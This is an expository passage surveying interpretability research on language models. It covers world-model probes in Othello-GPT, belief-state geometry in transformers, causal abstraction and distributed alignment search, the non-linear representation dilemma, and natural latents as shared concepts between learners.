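The best-studied example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but finding the colour of each disc requires working through these changes.

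*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer called Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves written as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The rate was still 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so memorising games can't explain the model's accuracy.

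They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe was only slightly more accurate on Othello-GPT (79.6 per cent) than on an untrained network (73.3 per cent). A probe that was itself a small neural network reached 98.3 per cent on Othello-GPT and 74.6 per cent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not linearly. For the version trained on championship games, which did badly on the output tests, accuracy was 90.6 per cent, or about six wrong squares per board.

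Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time with these labels, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. Black discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so converting one set of labels to the other requires combining a disc's label with whose turn it is. A small neural network can do this but a linear function can't, so both results are correct.

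The dispute shows how much the definition depends on the choice of M. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity, with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it is linear in distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They warn that a network may not use the features that seem natural to people.

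The control is weaker than the main result. A linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37 per cent, while guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game scored 61.8 per cent. A probe that does worse than this guessing fits badly, so its score is weak evidence of how much of the board an untrained network preserves.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a better comparison, close to the "learned" condition. Its baseline predicts the board from the moves alone, using which player placed each disc and when, but ignoring all flips. This baseline was right 80 per cent of the time for black and white, so the linear probe's 74 per cent can be explained without a world model. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline was right 81 per cent of the time and the linear probe 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A non-linear probe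 for black and white closed only 45 per cent of its gap, though Garg trained it on less data than Li and colleagues used. A baseline that guessed at flips would be harder to beat, but 99 per cent leaves little doubt that the network computes them.

*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that the "mine" and "yours" probes also work, though somewhat less accurately, in networks trained on several variants of the rules at once.

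### Changing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. For example, if seven moves were legal, they took the top seven predictions and counted how many illegal moves these included and how many legal moves they left out.

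Nanda and colleagues made similar edits by adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations in each layer.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
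| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

No legal game could produce the unreachable boards, so the network can't have memorized moves for them. The edits are therefore strong evidence that it computes legal moves from the board it represents. The edits differ from interchange interventions, which copy activations from another input.

The represented board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few empty squares are left, a shortcut may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs next to it. Yet editing the represented board still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms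 for finding moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg likewise regard the board as a world model that only partly explains the network's behaviour.

The link between the decoded board and the network's moves looks weaker in the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested. Choosing moves that confused the board probe was a poor way to force illegal replies. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the decoded board has only a limited causal role, although this evidence is less direct than editing the network's board representation would be.

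In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) object that decoding the board reveals little about whether a network has captured the rules by which the board changes. In games that contained illegal moves, they found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move had broken. They also scored moves with a method that needs no labelled examples, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They leave open whether the network uses any of this information.

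### When the state is uncertain

An Othello player can work out the board from the moves, but in many processes even a perfect observer can only give probabilities for the hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a network trained on such a process would represent these probabilities, which they call a belief state. The residual stream is the list of activations that each layer of a transformer reads, adds to and passes on.

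Their main example is a hidden Markov process called Mess3, which moves at random among three hidden states and emits a letter at each step. We can picture it as a mouse in a house with rooms A, B and C. At each step the mouse stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other rooms with probability 0.05. A faulty sensor then reports the right room with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

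An ideal observer who has seen nothing gives each room a probability of one third. After the first reading, A, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the next reading is B. The observer first allows for the mouse's possible move, then multiplies each room's probability by the chance that the sensor would report B from there, and finally divides by the total, 0.163, so that the results add up to 1:

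| Room | After reading A | After the mouse's next move | Times the chance of reading B | After readings A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| C | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

In matrix form, the new belief is ηT / (ηT1), where η is the old belief as a row and T holds the probabilities of moving from each room to each other room and getting the observed reading. 1 is a column of ones, so ηT1 is the sum of the entries of ηT.

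Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle with one corner per room. Updating on reading A maps the whole triangle to a smaller triangle towards corner A, and readings B and C do the same for their corners. Two readings give nine still smaller triangles, three give 27, and so on. In the long run, the possible beliefs form a fractal made of three smaller, distorted copies of itself.

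### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. They recorded the 64 activations in the last layer's residual stream for every possible input, and fitted a linear map from these to the three probabilities. The mapped points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

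A linear map from 64 numbers to three might produce a convincing picture by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which suggests it doesn't come from the architecture or the random starting weights. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

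In Mess3, the probability that the next reading is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability that the mouse is now in room A. Anyone who knows the correct probabilities for the next reading can therefore calculate the belief state with a linear formula. A network that predicts well must contain this information, so the belief state in Mess3 isn't "emergent" under the conditions proposed by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

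It does better on the "learned" condition. A linear function of the letters can get within 0.03 of the correct probability for each room when the input has two letters, but not when it is longer. Adding an A to the front of "A, B" raises the probability of room A by 0.18, while adding one to the front of "A, A" raises it by only 0.01. A linear function of the letters would have to add the same amount in both cases.

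A second process, called RRXOR, provides the missing test. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and 0 otherwise. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer must remember the first to predict the third. Different beliefs about the state of the process can therefore give the same prediction for the next bit.

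Shai and colleagues found that the network represented such beliefs distinctly. The distances between its representations matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-bit predictions. No single layer represented these beliefs well. The linear map worked only on the activations of all layers together, so probing each layer separately would have missed the beliefs.

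Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing belief states linearly, so good prediction doesn't require a linear representation. A linear probe could therefore fail on a network that tracks belief states in another form. Shai and colleagues didn't edit the belief states, so their experiments don't show whether the networks use them.

### Five processes at once

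These processes have at most five hidden states. A belief state that gave a probability to every possible Othello board would need far more numbers than a residual stream contains, and natural language is even more complicated.

Tracking each part of the world separately can save space. If five mice live in five separate three-room houses, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of rooms, and a belief about all of them takes 242 numbers. When the readings contain no information about how the mice's positions are related, two numbers per mouse are enough, or ten in total.

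In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a combination of five such processes. Each of the 432 possible tokens stood for one combination of readings, but nothing in the data indicated this. Capturing 95 per cent of the variation in the activations required about 100 dimensions at the start of training but only 11 by the end, whereas the full joint belief would have required 135. The dimensions for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other. Results were similar in a larger network with room for the joint belief, so a lack of space didn't force the compression.

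The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a token is genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five processes, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training, though with heavier noise they later used more. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards dividing the world into parts even when this makes their predictions worse. In these experiments, as in Mess3, the belief about each part can be worked out from the correct predictions for the next token. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how a network arranges its beliefs than about whether it has beliefs beyond those its predictions require.

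### Searching in language models

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies this test to text closer to ordinary language. A language model was trained on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. A linear map fitted to the model's activations on 4,000 documents could recover the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each state in 1,000 other documents, though with some noise. Decoding from a control model recovered these probabilities poorly but still identified the current state more often than chance, because ordinary text contains some of the same features. Identifying the most likely state is therefore a much weaker result than recovering the probabilities.

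With ordinary text, researchers also have to ask how much a probe could learn from the wording alone. Garg made this comparison for several published probes of Llama-2 models, using short strings of letters or words from the input as the baseline:

| What the probe predicts | Score from the wording | Score from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 |
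| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Age group of the user (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Truth of Spanish translations, after training on comparisons of numbers (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The world map and the truth probe clearly capture more than the wording of the input. The New York map may reflect little more than borough names and street numbers. The conversations in the age test were written to reveal the user's age, so that result can't show whether the model represents the user's age.

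Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Google's Gemma-2-9B without knowing in advance what the hidden states might be. He used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, and grouped features that pointed in related directions. In 13 groups, the combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a shape with four corners, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. When he grouped features at random for comparison, three groups passed the same screening.

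Such a shape can also appear when each feature covers its own region, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior of the shape, and none of the random groups did.

He also pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description. Only one group did well on both tests. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. Its steering score of 0.42 was the highest, but only slightly above the best random group's 0.36.

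This group's evidence has other gaps. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in text that Levinson hadn't altered, and the group's predictive advantage disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Pronouns often reveal grammatical person, so a comparison with the wording, like Garg's, would help show whether the model is tracking anything hidden. The other four groups that passed the predictive test couldn't also pass the steering test, because their corners lacked descriptions clear enough for it.

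## Causal abstraction as a definition of implementing an algorithm

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves, so the network uses that representation. Which algorithm it implements to get from the board to a legal move is a separate question. Claims that a network plans, adds or pursues a goal by a particular method raise the same question, because two networks can give identical answers by different methods.

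Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose we intervene on the network and then translate its state into the algorithm's terms. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we always get the same result by translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

### Two pairs of symbols

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of symbols and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, answering yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither.

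The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 records whether the first pair is equal, B2 does the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes if B1 and B2 have the same value. If the only symbols are 0 and 1, another algorithm is to count the 1s and answer yes if the number is even. Both algorithms are right on all 16 inputs, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses.

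Here is a network for the task, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues describe. ReLU(n) equals n if n is positive and 0 otherwise.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)      h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)      h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
y  = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) + ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
```

To translate, we read B1 as "equal" if h1 = h2, B2 as "equal" if h3 = h4, and the answer as yes if y = 0. We can test this translation with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces some of its activations with those from another input (the source).

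| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Network's answer | B1, B2 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 00 01 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | no | equal, unequal | no |
| Source: 10 11 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | no | unequal, equal | no |
| Base with h1, h2 (or B1) from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | unequal, unequal | yes |

The answer is no on both original inputs, so the yes can't be a copy of either answer. We should expect a yes if h1 and h2 play the role of B1. The network and the algorithm also agree for every other pair of inputs, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

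*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version of the definition, requires each variable to have a separate group of neurons, as B1 has here.

### Scoring and searching

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

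Intermediate scores can be misleading. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(P and Q) or R". They found activations that scored about 0.78 when tested as the location of the final answer. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps worked, one large group consisted mostly of inputs where P and Q were not both true. On those inputs the answer depends only on R, so activations that tracked only R could be mistaken for ones that encode the answer.

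Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the algorithm affects the score only through the answer it gives after each swap. They searched for variables without writing an algorithm, by listing the possible answers and stating how a swap should change them. On a standard benchmark, this worked about as well as the usual method. A high score, even a perfect one, is therefore evidence that a variable is in a particular place, but it supports equally every algorithm that gives the same answers after the swaps.

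The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which is needed because training tends to spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. If a and b are 1 and 2 in the base and 5 and 0 in the source, the neurons' values are (3, −1) in the base and (5, 5) in the source. Replacing either neuron's base value with its source value would change both variables. To change only a, we must add 4 to both neurons, which gives (7, 3), the correct values for a = 5 and b = 2.

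DAS learns such directions from examples. It rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, rotates back and lets the network finish its computation. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs. According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier researchers failed to find separate neurons for B1 and B2 in a network trained on the pairs task, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal B1 and B2.

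### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to study how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as points on a circle, so it might move six steps round from August. It might instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

They first located the step where the model combines its inputs. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping the starting month gave an IIA above 95 per cent. Just after it, the IIA was about 80 points lower, and swapping the resulting month had begun to work.

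To find out what the model computes there, they transplanted activations between questions about months and ordinary sums. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months. Conversely, activations from "six months after August" made it complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. The expected sum appeared in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers with an extra hundred as correct. Totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March, so the model was not only moving round a circle of 12 months.

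The transplants also helped explain the model's mistakes. On month questions the model had answered wrongly, 63 per cent of transplants still produced the correct sum. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that part of the layer. The same 28 neurons also handle weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. A success rate of 60 per cent is far from exact abstraction, but the addition algorithm correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers moved activations between tasks, even though they had run DAS on each task separately.

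### Why any algorithm fits any network

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. A network might store a variable in some more tangled form, so it seems reasonable to allow any invertible translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition then becomes trivial. Every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

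- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

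These conditions are fairly mild for language models. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The pairs task illustrates the idea of the proof. We can number its 16 inputs from 1 (00 00) to 16 (11 11). Because every input produces different activations, some map turns the activations into new coordinates that each identify the input. We can call one coordinate B1 and another B2. Both are then easy to decode, since the number of an input determines everything about that input.

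Suppose we insert the B1 coordinate from input 12 (10 11) into input 2 (00 01). The B1 coordinate now indicates input 12, while the others still indicate input 2. No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations the map translates it back into. The first pair of input 12 is unequal and so is the second pair of input 2, so the algorithm would output yes. We therefore choose activations that lead the rest of the network to output yes, which exist by the third assumption. Every combination can have its own such activations, because the possible activations are uncountable and the combinations are countable.

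Every swap now produces the algorithm's answer, but only because we built those answers into the map. We could build another map the same way for the algorithm that counts 1s. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data. Their non-linear maps were neural networks designed to be invertible.

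On a small network trained on the pairs task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also gave an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which, for instance, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The two smallest models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them. Models of every size reached near-perfect IIA with random weights. Such models can't do the task,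 which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiments show that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

The learned maps also worked on test sentences that were not in their training data. This does not follow from the proof, because the map it constructs is essentially a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues leave the cause open. The learned maps probably learned the task itself. Even an untrained network passes on information about its input, and a map with several layers could learn to work out who gave the mango and then select activations that produce the other name. Sutter and colleagues also found that IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, which fits this explanation.

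Sutter and colleagues could not align one algorithm with the network trained for the pairs task. The algorithm copies the first symbol into a variable and computes the answer from that variable and the other symbols. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed at around 50 per cent even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, since the activations do seem to contain the first symbol.

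### Does a rock run programs?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already raised this problem. They argued that simple accounts of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a program. For example, a rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms and cools. If we may pair these states with the successive states of a program however we like, the rock counts as running the program.

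David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an implementation must also have the right causal structure. It has to behave correctly in situations that never occurred, and separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. Causal abstraction makes both requirements exact, but that may not solve the problem.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument than the originals, because its translations meet both requirements. The theorem is weaker in another respect, because it covers only systems that already give the right answers. It doesn't imply, for example, that a rock runs a chess program. But this restriction helps little when researchers want to know how a network works, because they usually know its answers already and are trying to find out its method.

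### Simple maps or powerful ones

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps such as rotations may miss variables that a network uses, while sufficiently powerful maps can find any variable in any network.

Many researchers accept the first risk. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, citing the theorem as their reason. A linear map can do little computation of its own, so its success is better evidence about the network than a nonlinear map's. There is also reason to think that networks store variables along directions, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums and can easily read variables stored that way.

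Linear searches can also fail, which a useful test must be able to do. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. On new problems, swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version of the model and 12.5 per cent in the other.

But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have shown clearly non-linear representations, in which a vector's direction indicates the symbol and its size indicates the position. Geiger and colleagues know of no comparable example in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself contribute to the score.

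The swaps can also give misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including DAS, often create activations that no ordinary input produces. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Such a point may trigger a pathway that the network never normally uses, which can make a false hypothesis appear to be confirmed. Grant and colleagues used an extra training penalty to keep the swapped activations of a 7-billion-parameter model closer to natural ones without losing accuracy.

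This is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't rule out the theorem's construction, because the map could send each combination to a point extremely close to the activations of an ordinary input that has the required answer.

Another option is to report how complex a map has to be to reach high IIA. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including at the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity required therefore distinguishes trained from untrained networks, even though the eight-layer map fits both almost perfectly. There is still no principled rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy can justify. Researchers had the same argument about probes and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled it.

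### Implementing without explaining

Geiger and colleagues instead define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. They are willing to accept this definition even when every translation is permitted, because any valid translation gives an experimenter a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

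They describe a circuit that computes the answer to the pairs task from all four symbols in a single step, and also has an idle variable that records whether the first pair is equal. We can translate this circuit into the algorithm with B1 and B2 by calling the idle variable B1 and defining B2 as whether B1 agrees with the answer. To intervene on B1, we would then have to rewrite the function that computes the answer. Many people would deny that this circuit compares the two pairs. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about good explanation.

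A good explanation, in their view, predicts what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child has learned the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she compares each pair and then compares the results. This explanation predicts that she will also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A translation constructed to fit a fixed list of inputs gives no basis for predictions about new ones.

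They also argue that part of a network represents that two faces match only if it carries information about whether they match, the network uses that information, and the representation can be wrong. Because of the last condition, a less accurate abstraction may be the better explanation. If a network makes a mistake on one input, an algorithm that includes the mistake fits the network better than one that compares the faces correctly, but only the correct algorithm lets us call the mistake a misrepresentation. Llama's wrong answers about months are a real example. An algorithm that adds and converts correctly doesn't reproduce them, but it allowed Feucht and colleagues to find the step that had failed.

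By this standard, the arithmetic result is well supported. Directions found by probes trained only on ordinary sums could also steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to amplify those directions tenfold. By contrast, the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another. Under this standard, however, whether a network "really" uses an algorithm no longer has a single answer. An explanation may predict the network's behaviour on new names but not in a new language, and whether that is good enough depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

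### Better measurement

Some recent work tries to make the scores more reliable. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested over thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, and on versions with deliberately wrong explanations. The only measures that reliably distinguished right from wrong explanations intervened on the system and also disturbed the parts that the explanation treated as irrelevant. IIA does not check those parts, or whether intermediate variables take the right values. A new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, checks both and passed every test. However, Méloux and colleagues wrote the maps from system to explanation by hand, so their benchmark doesn't show whether the measure would detect a powerful map trained to fit the wrong algorithm.

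IIA is also an estimate from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for such scores, including some that remain valid if researchers check the results as they come in. With the simplest method, about 4,600 swaps are enough to estimate IIA to within 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence. The estimate applies only to the chosen inputs and swaps, and swapping half of the variables at once is a harsher test than swapping a tenth. Some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. But these intervals can't help with the dilemma, because a near-perfect score on an untrained network could be estimated just as precisely.

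Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks implement the same algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With unlimited translations, all algorithms for a task would be equivalent wherever the theorem applies. In practice, they create variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is close to 1 when this comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

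They tested this on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks implemented six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families solve it differently. The method can therefore distinguish networks that give the same answers in different ways. It measures similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it too relies on the assumption that networks store the relevant information linearly.

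## Natural latents and the search for shared concepts

In the work on Othello-GPT and Llama's arithmetic, researchers chose a variable, such as the colour of a disc or a sum, and searched the network for it. But a network's goals might concern things that nobody has thought to look for, or involve concepts that group things differently from ours. If a network trained to find cheese has a concept that also covers yellow soap, saying that it wants cheese misdescribes its goal.

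According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners in the same environment settle on largely the same high-level concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, its main proponent, divided it into three claims in 2021:

- In most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about one part that matters far away.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought.
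- A wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.

If all three are true, researchers can describe in ordinary words what a network's goals are about. Wentworth's approach to AI safety, outlined in *The Plan* (2025), depends on this. Researchers would look through an AI's internal concepts for one that makes a good target, then redirect the AI's search towards it.

### Mediation and redundancy

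Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact definition of a concept that different learners could share. A latent variable, or latent, is one that a model includes but nobody observes directly. Suppose we observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

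Mediation means that Λ accounts for all the dependence between the parts, so once Λ is known, one part provides no further information about the other. Redundancy means that Λ can be determined from either part alone. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature roughly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motions of molecules in two distant chunks are unrelated.

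Another example is 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias, split into two halves. If the true chance of a six is one in six, an estimate from 500 rolls is typically within 1.7 percentage points of it, so both halves give nearly the same answer. Once we know the bias, we learn nothing more about the second half from the first. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent. It would not be one if each roll were treated as a separate part, because a single roll is very weak evidence about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds also get worse as the number of parts grows.

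The approximate version measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the information the parts still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing only the part that reveals less about it.

Reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The table compares four possible latents. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the redundancy error in the second row, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

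| Candidate latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, which says nothing about the coin | 3.9 | 0 |
| Whether the first batch was mostly heads | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Share of heads in the first batch, in ten equal bands | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Exact number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 6.1 |

The exact bias of the coin isn't in the table because no finite number of flips can determine it. The bias does better under a looser, "stochastic" version of redundancy, which requires only that one part gives nearly as much information about Λ as both parts together. Its mediation error is then zero and its redundancy error is half a bit. Longer batches don't reduce the redundancy error, because doubling the data always narrows the estimate by the same proportion.

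Some pairs of variables have no good natural latent. If two yes-or-no signals match 80 per cent of the time, and each is equally likely to be yes or no, they share only 0.28 bits of information. A constant latent captures none of it, while a latent that copies one signal leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty for anyone who sees only the other.

### When one agent's concept translates into another's

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

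A natural latent is enough because fixing the value of Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice can work out her latent from either part, and the two answers always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Alice's latent can't vary either.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including a complete record of X₁ or a complete record of X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

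Mediation ensures that a latent captures everything the two batches share. A constant can be translated into anyone's terms, and "mostly heads" very nearly can, but both leave out most of the shared information. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information.

The theorem is about ideal agents and doesn't show that trained networks will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between the parts, so it suits a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it suits a system with some unreliable inputs.

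Even then, two networks could store the same natural latent in different forms. For example, if two separate stretches of a planet's orbit around a sun of known mass are observed without error, each stretch determines the whole orbit, so the orbit is a natural latent. A network could store it as an ellipse and a position along that ellipse, or as the planet's position and velocity at one moment. The Keplerian and Newtonian networks that Liu and colleagues trained differed in much this way. *The Plan* lists the choice of representation among the problems that natural latents leave open.

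### Errors, small disagreements and the choice of parts

Trained networks will meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem is useful only if small errors have small effects. This is true of errors in mediation and redundancy. In the coin example, the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines "mostly heads" to within about 0.12 bits.

Disagreements about predictions are harder to handle. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes a "tiny mixtures" problem, in which small differences between the two agents' predictions can make the theorems fail badly. The agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, but two networks trained on fixed data cannot run experiments themselves, and their predictions never match exactly.

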